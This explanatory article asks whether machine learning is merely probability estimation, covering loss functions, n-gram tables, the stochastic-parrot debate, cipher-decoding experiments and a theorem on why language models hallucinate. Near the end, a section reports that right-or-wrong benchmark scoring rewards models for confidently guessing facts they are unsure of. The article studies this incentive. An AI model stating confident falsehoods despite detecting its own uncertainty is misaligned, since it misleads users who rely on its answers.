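# Is machine learning just estimating probabilities from data?

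## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most of its recent results come from artificial neural networks, the best known of which are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People often call these systems statistics, either to explain them or to dismiss them. According to this description, training a network only refines its estimates of how probable one thing is given another, and everything the network does afterwards amounts to reading off those estimates.

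Part of the description is an undisputed theorem. Problems arise when people use it to settle what happens inside a trained network or what such a network could ever do. Understanding the theorem's limits requires knowing what a network is and what training does to it.

### Weights, tokens and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe training as the gradual adjustment of these weights to lower a loss function, which measures how badly the network does its task. The training program runs an example through the network, computes the loss, works out whether slightly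 increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Engineers don't choose the individual weights, and nobody can tell what a network has learned just by reading through them.

A language model works on text that a separate program, the tokenizer, has already split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The set of permitted tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed before training starts (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Commercial vocabularies typically hold 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000 (*LABOR-LLM*, 2024). The tokenizer may not split words where a linguist would. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) report that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met",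 "aph" and "ysics". They also report that GPT-3 handled 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which largely explains why such models struggled with arithmetic on long numbers.

Given the tokens so far, the model outputs one probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". To write text, the surrounding program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the entire string:

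P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar reads "given". Predicting one token at a time is therefore no narrower a job than assigning a probability to every possible document.

A commercial chatbot is first trained to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers then adjust the same weights using examples of good answers, human rankings of answers, or rewards. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that post-training changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter on a neutral core.

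### What the loss rewards

The loss function in pretraining is cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, and if it gave 0.25, the penalty is 2 bits. The penalty is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

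Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in some context and q for the model's estimates. The expected loss splits into two sums:

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The sum that contains only p is the entropy of the text. It measures how uncertain the next token is for a predictor that has the exact probabilities, and training cannot reduce it. The sum that compares p with q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

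Suppose that in a small language the word after "the" is "cat" half the time, "dog" a quarter of the time and "mat" a quarter of the time. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. An untrained model that gives each word a probability of one third has a cross-entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Training can reduce this by at most 0.085 bits, down to the entropy. A model that correctly ranks "cat" first but gives it too high a probability, with 0.9 for "cat" and 0.05 for each of the others, has a cross-entropy of about 2.24 bits, which is considerably worse than the untrained model's.

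Better probability estimates lower the loss, and a model that outputs the true conditional probabilities achieves the lowest possible loss. This theorem concerns an ideal minimum, but an actual training run uses a finite sample and may stop well short of that minimum. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a next-token predictor can be trained on many samples from a distribution and still fail on that distribution.

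The ideal is also more demanding than the phrase "next token" suggests. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) adapts a 1982 theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Yao to show that if some test can tell the model's next several tokens apart from real text, the model's next-token loss can be lowered. A model whose loss could not be lowered any further would therefore have to write whole passages that pass such tests, even though training scored it only on single tokens.

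A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 should come next about 70% of the time. Calibration is a much weaker property than skill, because a model that ignored the context and gave every token its overall frequency in the text would be calibrated but nearly useless. Still, minimizing the loss favors calibration. If tokens given a probability of 0.7 come next only half the time, lowering that probability to 0.5 and scaling up the others reduces the loss.

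### Counting, and where it runs out

The oldest way to estimate such probabilities is to count. For example, in the corpus "the cat sat on the mat . the dog saw the cat .", which has thirteen tokens including full stops, we can tally which tokens come directly after each token.

| Token | What followed it | Estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| the | cat 2, dog 1, mat 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| cat | sat 1, full stop 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
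| dog | saw 1 | 1 |
| sat | on 1 | 1 |
| saw | the 1 | 1 |
| on | the 1 | 1 |
| mat | full stop 1 | 1 |
| full stop | the 1 | 1 |

This is a bigram table, the simplest useful n-gram model. An n-gram model predicts the next token from how often it followed the last few tokens. The row for "the" gives the same probabilities as the worked example, so the table reaches the minimum loss on that row.

The table fails on new text. The words "dog sat" never occur together in the corpus, so the table gives "sat" a probability of zero after "dog", and encoding a single occurrence would take infinitely many bits. Engineers fix this by reserving a little probability for unseen pairs. The crudest method gives "dog sat" and "dog on" the same probability, because nothing in the table connects dogs with cats.

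Claude Shannon did the same with letters in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He got strings such as "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ" when the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, and "OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS" when he used the letter frequencies of English. When he drew each letter according to how often it follows the one before it, the result started to look like a language, as in "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS". Futility Closet's *English by Degrees* (2014) reprints the series.

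We can measure this progress in bits per letter. Treating all letters as equally probable takes 4.76 bits, and using the letter frequencies of English reduces that to 4.03, according to Goshen College's *Entropy of the English language*. A table of letter triples reduces it to 2.77, according to *Entropy of English*, lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. The slides also give Shannon's estimates, as low as 0.6 to 1.3 bits, from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a passage after seeing up to a hundred preceding letters. The difference comes from everything a reader knows that a table of triples lacks, from vocabulary to the plot of the story.

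Tables of longer sequences don't solve the problem, because the number of possible sequences soon far exceeds the amount of text available. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible pairs, which is manageable, but 50,000⁵ possible sequences of five tokens, or about 3 × 10²³. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to Millière and Buckner. That much text contains at most 2 trillion five-token sequences, roughly one for every 150 billion possibilities. Most of those possibilities are gibberish, but many sensible five-word phrases have never appeared anywhere, and chatbot prompts run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Shannon noted in his 1951 sequel, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, that the estimates become more erratic and uncertain as the sequences get longer.

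For nearly all long contexts, then, there is no count to look up, so a model has to generalise from other contexts. Neural networks do this by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts closer together, so what the network learns about "cat sat" also raises the probability of "dog sat". Early versions gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a lender. The transformer, the design behind current language models, recomputes each token's vector at every layer using the other tokens in the passage. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, this lets the vector for "it" incorporate information from "class".

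### From Shannon to the stochastic parrot

A year after Shannon's paper, the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in a memorandum that computers could translate languages by statistical means, and n-gram models descend from that line of work. Linguists mostly rejected statistical approaches. Stephens and Bialek (2010), two physicists, describe opposition to them as the foundation of forty years of linguistic theory. For most of that time, "statistical" referred to a research programme with modest results. When the programme began to produce fluent prose, people started using the word to suggest that the prose was less than it seemed.

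The popular phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, guided by probabilities "but without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that language pairs forms with meanings but the training data contain only forms, so the model has no access to meaning, and its text cannot rest on communicative intent or on "any model of the world". In this account, readers supply the coherence, because people interpret any fluent text as somebody's attempt to communicate.

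Others accept the description without meaning it as an insult. In 2024 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan considered whether language models do more than "just" predict tokens and answered that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He added that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before, so he agrees with the parrot view about the engineering but differs sharply from it on what the models can do.

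Lin collects further slogans, such as "glorified autocomplete" and "the average of the internet, edited for tone", and notes that several began as limited analogies or as one part of a longer argument. The parrot stood for a wide critique of scale, data and social harm, but it became a general theory of what language models are once people used it outside that context.

### Three claims under one name

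Shanahan and Bender's group can use nearly the same words and disagree about almost everything because "just statistics" covers three separate claims.

The claim about the objective is that training rewards a network for better probability estimates. This is true of pretraining by construction, as the decomposition of the cross-entropy shows, but as stated it is often false of post-training. The clearest case is when developers reward a model for reaching correct answers rather than for matching text.

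The claim about the mechanism is that a trained network works by matching surface patterns and stored frequencies. The bigram table works that way. Whether a given network does too depends on its internal computation.

The claim about abilities is that a trained network can only recombine or interpolate what was in its data. This claim is about results, and a single clear counterexample would refute its general form, though people disagree about what counts as clear.

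The claim about the objective doesn't imply either of the other two. In Shannon's experiment, for example, people predicted the next letter, and he scored them in bits, as he did his tables. The score measured how good the predictions were, not how people made them, so a good score doesn't show that a person has a table of letter frequencies in her head or that she can only recombine letters.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) makes a similar argument with two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact can't explain why the baseball model is good on the pitchers of the 1970s and hopeless on whisking an egg. A defender of the statistical description can fairly reply that the two models were trained on different data. But the explanation then depends on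 what each network extracted from its data and in what form, which is a question about the mechanism rather than the objective. The paper also distinguishes the charge that language models are parrots from the claim that they are token predictors. The parrot charge concerns meaning, and a device that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to what the words mean.

People also make the opposite mistake of inferring that a model has human intelligence because it predicts tokens well. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) lists this inference as a fallacy. The paper also claims that models trained on text lack the grounding they would need for world models. A world model here is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and that the network uses to produce its output. Whether text-like data can produce one is an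 empirical question, which researchers have studied, for instance, in Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from a board game.

### Two meanings of probability

The word "probability" can mean two things in these arguments. It can mean an observed frequency, such as "cat" following "the" in two cases out of four. It can also mean a degree of belief, which is how strongly the available evidence justifies expecting an outcome, whether or not anything like it has happened before. For example, meteorologists give tomorrow a 30% chance of rain even though tomorrow will happen only once.

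Suppose a document contains "4,817 × 3,962 =" and this product appears nowhere in the training data. The observed frequency of each continuation is zero out of zero, so counting past continuations can't provide an estimate. But anyone who can multiply will put nearly all of the probability on 19,084,954 and leave a little for misprints, and this estimate gets a much lower cross-entropy loss than most others would.

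The argument that machine learning is "just statistics" tends to switch between the two meanings. Its premise, that training improves probability estimates, holds in the wide sense, where an estimate may draw on any amount of calculation. Its conclusion, that the network only reflects how often things occurred together, needs the narrow sense. A model's output is a degree of belief only in the technical sense of a number between 0 and 1 assigned given a context; whether the model believes anything is a separate question. Calibration connects the two meanings by comparing a set of these numbers with how often the predicted outcomes occurred.

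### The redescription fallacy

The most common shortcut in this debate is the redescription fallacy, named by Millière and Buckner in their 2024 survey. It is the argument that a system cannot have some capacity because its operations can be described in plainer terms, as statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is firing neurons. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, they identify two mistakes in the version of the argument that appeals to token prediction. It overlooks post-training, which optimises models for things other than prediction, and it treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

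The complaint that the claim overlooks post-training is the weaker of the two. Grzankowski and his co-authors make it with an analogy. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children played with it, its makers reworked it as a toy, so it is now a toy. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though people use it as a lubricant, because nobody redesigned it for that purpose. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers have reworked them to answer questions. This is a decent argument about what to call a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to a model that has only been pretrained, and it doesn't explain how either kind of model works inside. The other complaint, that the claim confuses a model's objective with a description of the model, applies to both kinds.

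Millière and Buckner limit their charge of fallacy by accepting that a deflationary description counts against a capacity if it comes with evidence that a system of that kind cannot have it. Some evidence of this sort comes from complexity theory, which has proofs that certain kinds of transformers cannot solve certain problems without changes to their design or extra steps when they run. Exposing the fallacy does not show that a language model has any capacity.

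"Deep Learning Is Function Approximation" (2024), an essay by the programmer Zack Davis that led to a public exchange, takes the textbook view. Davis avoids terms such as "neural network" and "training" and describes the technique as a statistician might: one chooses a very flexible family of functions and adjusts the parameters until the function fits a set of example inputs and outputs. He says the surprise of the past decade is that the fitted function also does well on inputs outside the examples. One of his illustrations is a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. The older method behind it kept a table with the value of each action in each situation. As with the bigram table, this is useless when the exact situation almost never recurs, so the researchers replaced the table with a network.

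Davis argued that there is no reason to expect a network to contain its loss function, just as a straight line fitted to data points does not contain a procedure for minimising squared error. He was responding to the view that training resembles breeding an animal that may turn on its owner. Critics replied that "function" is so broad a word that describing a network as approximating one rules out nothing. A chess engine, for example, computes a function from positions to moves by searching ahead, and a network that approximates that function well enough may search too. One critic added that many functions fit any set of examples, and that no theory predicts which one training will find.

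Davis is right about what kind of process training is, and that a loss function means little until the data is specified. His critics are right that the name of the technique doesn't determine how the resulting function works. Davis conceded that a fitted function could in principle implement an agent, and he denied that he was calling the technology harmless. The two sides were mostly defending different claims, since he was describing the training objective and they were describing the mechanism.

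### How to test the mechanism and the abilities

If descriptions cannot settle the matter, experiments are needed. Subject-verb agreement in English is the standard example of how they work. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although the nearest noun is "cabinet".

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that being grammatical is different from being statistically frequent. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is both nonsensical and ungrammatical. He reasoned that since neither had appeared in English text, a statistical model would treat both as equally remote from English. The objection holds for a table of counts, where both sentences have a count of zero, but it assumes that a statistical model can use only whether a string has occurred. A model that generalises can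 give two unseen strings very different probabilities, and one can test whether those probabilities separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones.

Researchers test whether a language model follows syntactic structure by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A bigram table uses only the last word, "cabinet", so it will tend to favour "is". So will a model that relies on the heuristic "agree with the nearest noun". A heuristic is a local rule that gives the right answer for some inputs without representing the general rule. This one works for a great many English sentences, so the test places a singular noun between the plural subject and the verb. According to Millière and Buckner, a large body of such studies finds that the predictions of modern language models follow abstract syntactic structure, including links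 between distant words that linguists once thought statistical learners could not learn.

Good scores alone are not enough to tell whether a model has learned the general rule or a cleverer heuristic. At a minimum, researchers should test it on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training. This rules out literal look-up, provided the examples have not leaked into the training text by another route, which is hard to guarantee when that text is a large part of the internet. It does not rule out interpolation, which is prediction for cases sufficiently similar to the training examples, as opposed to extrapolation, which is prediction where the training data offer little or no support. More careful sceptics grant that language models produce new sentences but argue that they succeed mainly by interpolating. They point out that a superficial change in the wording of a task can make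 performance collapse.

Out-of-distribution tests, whose cases differ systematically from the training data, address this directly. Millière and Buckner report that one group trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were adjacent, then tested them on sentences with many words between the two. The models still got subject-verb agreement right. A rule about neighbouring words and the real rule of English fit that training text equally well, so the result is some evidence about which one the networks had learned.

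Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because a model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. In tests that use artificial languages, standard transformers score almost perfectly when they have to put familiar words into familiar structures. In one study, they failed almost completely when the test required new structures, such as a deeper nesting of phrases. This seemed to be strong support for the claim about abilities, but later work traced much of the failure to accidental features of the notation the benchmark required for answers. The same kind of network did significantly better after researchers removed those features.

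A more basic limit of behavioural evidence is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in a huge database of possible conversations. An observer could not detect the lookup from the machine's behaviour. Real language models don't work this way, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But Block's example explains why researchers want to examine the inner workings of models.

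The basic tool is the probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen feature from a network's internal activity. To look for grammatical number, for example, researchers run many sentences through the model, record the activity at one layer as a vector, and fit a classifier to predict "singular" or "plural" from the vector. If the classifier works on sentences it wasn't fitted on, the activity carries information about number. The network might still not use that information.

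So researchers intervene, deliberately changing a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as predicted. In a 2022 study, researchers erased the information about grammatical number (singular or plural) from a model's internal activity and found that its subject–verb agreement got worse. The model had therefore been relying on that information, since erasing something merely correlated with its output would not have had this effect. This is evidence against the simple form of the claim about the mechanism, because the number of the true subject depends on the sentence's structure and cannot be worked out from counts of neighbouring words. However, the finding covers only one grammatical feature, and a network could represent number faithfully while handling much else by stored associations. It also does not answer Chomsky's separate argument that children hear too little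 speech to learn grammar without innate constraints, because language models read orders of magnitude more words than any child hears.

Researchers can use both instruments together to learn from a model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a plural verb for a singular subject. Millière and Buckner suggest checking what the probe reads at that moment. If it reads "plural", the researcher can push the activity towards the values that the probe reads as "singular", changing nothing else. If the verb then comes out right, the error lay in what the network had represented, not in how it then used that representation.

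## Errors on ciphers and birthdays that follow the statistics of the training text

Researchers can also learn from a model's mistakes without examining its internals. If a network only reproduces the statistics of its training text, its errors should follow those statistics even on tasks where frequency has no bearing on the right answer. Experiments with ciphers confirmed this prediction in surprising detail, and a theorem about facts such as birthdays shows why pretraining produces some false statements. These two results are the strongest evidence for the statistical description.

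### Decoding a simple cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

To decode a message in a shift cipher, you move each letter back by the same number of places. In rot-13, where that number is 13, "bjy" decodes to "owl". B is letter 2, and 2 − 13 is −11, so you add 26 to get 15, or O. J is letter 10, which gives −3 and then 23, or W. Y is letter 25, which gives 12, or L. The procedure is the same for every message and involves no guessing, so it shouldn't matter whether the answer is a common word or a rare one.

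In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a language model's accuracy in decoding a sentence would depend on how probable the decoded sentence was. They took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by using another language model to swap in grammatical but unlikely words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and a third by shuffling the words of the second ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They encoded all three sets in rot-13, checked that the coded versions were about equally improbable as text, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences exactly, and 13% of the shuffled ones.

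The same thing happened on other tasks that have one correct answer and a simple procedure for finding it.

| Task for GPT-4 | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin back into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The tokenizer, which gives these models chunks of words instead of letters, probably doesn't explain the errors. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly when asked, and two of the four tasks don't involve letters.

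McCoy and his co-authors had derived their prediction from Bayes' rule, the formula for combining evidence with prior expectations:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded letters. The second, the prior, measures how probable that answer is as English. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a likelihood of zero, so the prior has no effect. If decoding is slightly uncertain, several candidates have nonzero likelihoods, and the prior helps determine which one is chosen.

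Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a rot-13 message ends "a bridge of their bjy", where "bjy" decodes to "owl". The rot-13 for "own" is "bja", which differs by one letter. Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" in that position, and that the model's decoding of the letters favours "owl" by 9 to 1. The combined odds are then 1,000 to 9, or about 111 to 1, in favour of "own", and the model writes the wrong word. If its decoding favoured "owl" by 100,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of "owl", even with the same knowledge of English.

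GPT-4 made this mistake. In a follow-up test, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, and both models wrote the expected word more often than the correct one. "Owl" became "own", "otters" became "others", and "a very beige responsibility" became "a very big responsibility". *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar error by GPT-4o with nonsense words. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o explained the method correctly but wrote "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", turning the first word into English.

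When GPT-4 could work out almost nothing from the enciphered letters, its answer depended mainly on its prior, meaning how likely it considered a sentence before seeing the cipher. For example, it decoded a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper, enciphered with a shift of 10, as "To be or not to be, that is the question".

The frequency of the task also mattered. The most common cipher shifts in a large sample of web text are 13, 1 and 3. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It could sometimes multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it scored zero on multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

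Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on sorting into the first and 32% on the second. Sorting numbers serves as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on those, so sorting backwards isn't what makes the reverse alphabetical task hard.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in the journal version of this work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The pattern mostly held. Gemini failed on every cipher, and Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, although its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13. They conclude that unlikely answers and rare tasks are harder for these models than likely answers and common tasks, but they explicitly don't claim that the models can't handle them.

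### Reasoning models and newer tests

GPT-4 had to answer immediately in most of these experiments. OpenAI used rewards to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. One might expect such a model to avoid these errors.

Training for reasoning left some of these errors in place. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages but 47% of the least probable. Even its worst result was far better than GPT-4's. On all four tasks tested, the model also tended to write more intermediate tokens when the answer was improbable.

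The gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished with o1. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words and 3% at doing it with the second letters, whereas o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. However, o1 needed far more tokens for the second letters. On a harder sorting task that used only words starting with "i", it also did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

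Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the current size of the effect is unknown. Two related tests suggest that it persists. In *CipherBank* (2025), all the models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many errors on names when they decrypted messages in two of the harder ciphers. Names are the part of a message that context predicts least, so these errors are consistent with the effect, but the test didn't vary the probability of the answers.

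The other test, in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), gave GPT-5 short programs that compare two numbers, one for each of the 1,681 pairs of whole numbers from −20 to 20. When the programs were written in a way that went against the usual expectations, GPT-5 used more tokens and still scored lower. Allowing it more tokens didn't fix this. The effect was in the same direction as in the o1 study, although here the notation was unfamiliar rather than the answer.

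### Birthdays that appear only once

The journal version of the Embers study also asked five models for the birthdays of public figures, and all five did much better when the person's name was more probable as text. Unlike the answer to a cipher, a birthday can't be worked out from the question, so a model has to guess if the date wasn't in its training data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in autumn, when his birthday falls. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The paper proves that a model that has learned its training text well must produce some, even if the text contains no errors.

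The proof starts from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the (true) training text and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Write E for the number of possible errors and V for the number of valid statements. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem then says:

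rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgements) − V/E − δ

The judge can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting true statements. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/E and will sometimes produce it. Suppose instead that it rejects truths that make up 20% of the real text. If the model is well calibrated, statements below the cut-off will also make up about 20% of its output. The true ones among these can account for very little of that 20%, since each has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of it must be errors. The factor of 2 is there because true statements and errors each make up only half of the test.

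The term δ measures miscalibration at this one cut-off. It is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss when one scales those probabilities up or down together, so a base model trained close to the minimum loss should have a small δ.

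The term V/E is tiny for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". That leaves the rate at which the judge must fail. The judge can't do better than chance on dates that never appeared in training, so this rate depends on how much of the text's probability belongs to people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

Alan Turing devised a method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, for estimating the chance that the next item will be new. It is roughly the share of items in the sample that have appeared exactly once. For example, suppose a sample contains ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two people known only from their obituaries. The estimate is 2 in 10. This works because a statement picked at random from the ten has a 2 in 10 chance of being about someone the other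 nine don't mention, in which case it would have been new to a reader of those nine.

For facts without any pattern, the theorem becomes a bound in terms of s, the share of training statements about people whose birthdays appear only once. With N statements in the training text, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If N is 100 million and s is 20%, the second term subtracts 0.55 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.46, so a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at a rate of at least about 18%. With only a million statements, the third term would subtract almost 12 points, and the bound would drop below 8%. The usual summary, that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% hallucinations, applies to very large samples. The lower bound could not be much higher, because the paper describes a calibrated learner whose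 error rate in the 100-million case is at most 20.1%.

Kalai and his co-authors argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that match the distribution of their training text, and so reject the popular claim that they are always inevitable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would a database of checked answers attached to a calculator, but both would be bad at predicting text in which people state birthdays. Pretraining rewards matching the distribution, but post-training can move a model away from it.

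### Assumptions and objections

The birthday bound assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is about right for birthdays but wrong for most facts. A model that has never read what language a person grew up speaking can make a good guess from her birthplace. The more such patterns there are, the less we can learn from counting the facts that appear only once. The theorem also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that every fact has one wording, and that prompts come from the same distribution as the training text. The paper argues that these assumptions favor the models, because dropping them would tend to raise the error rate.

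Another worry is how a false statement is defined. The bound for birthdays goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact in that framework is whatever the distribution of documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, so new statements that are true no longer count as hallucinations. But it still treats every error alike. A biography with one wrong date scores the same as one invented from start to finish, which the paper lists among its limits.

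The theorem's generality is the main limit on its support for the statistical description. It applies to any procedure that learns from the same statements, not just to transformers or next-token prediction. A careful historian who had read only those statements would get about as many birthdays wrong if she had to write new ones that mentioned unfamiliar people as often as the originals did. The errors come from missing information and the requirement to match the text, so the theorem supports the claim about the objective, but it doesn't show how a network stores the birthdays it gets right.

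Other errors depend on how the model computes. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model can't use the "She" in "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because its only input is "out of". On an even mix of "she" and "he" sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

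"Why Language Models Hallucinate" makes a similar point by asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Assuming the two models learned from similar text, R1 did better because of its procedure, not because it had different statistics available.

### Why tests reward guessing

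Developers could train models after pretraining to admit ignorance, but Kalai and his co-authors think that this partly fails because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has only a 10% chance of getting a date right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores none, so always guessing gives the highest expected score. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth can give some credit for admitting uncertainty.

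Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, then guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1. Some school and university entrance exams have used the same idea.

This part of the explanation has little to do with text statistics. A model could detect its own uncertainty about a birthday and still state one, because developers select models that do well on tests that reward bluffing. A confident falsehood therefore isn't always evidence of pattern matching. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to bluff, since a search can fail to return a clear answer.

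### N-gram rules and reworded problems

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) supports the claim about the mechanism more directly, by comparing a transformer with tables of n-gram counts. It found that simple rules based on these counts agree with the transformer's top prediction in most contexts, which suggests that much of everyday prediction needs nothing more sophisticated.

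But agreement on the top word is a weak test of whether two systems work the same way. A count table, a transformer and a young child would all complete "once upon a" with "time". Telling the theories apart requires contexts where the next word is less obvious, such as a long passage in which the right word depends on something said three paragraphs earlier. A model can also agree with a table on the most probable word but differ on all the other probabilities, which account for much of the loss.

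Rewording problems is one way to test for errors in those harder cases. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates, so that the names and numbers could vary while the reasoning stayed the same. Accuracy fell when the numbers changed, and fell much further when the problem included a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. Here is an invented example: "Ana picks 40 apples on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, five of them smaller than average. How many apples does she have?" The answer is 65, but a model that has learned to use every number will subtract the five.

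Textbook problems rarely contain a number that plays no part in the solution, so using all the numbers works for nearly every problem in the training text. If a model's accuracy falls after a change that leaves the mathematics the same, that is good evidence that it was relying on a shortcut like this one or had seen the original problems before. These results describe systems available in 2024. Reasoning training greatly improved performance on rare tasks in the o1 study, so the drops may not be the same size in later models.

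### From errors to the mechanism

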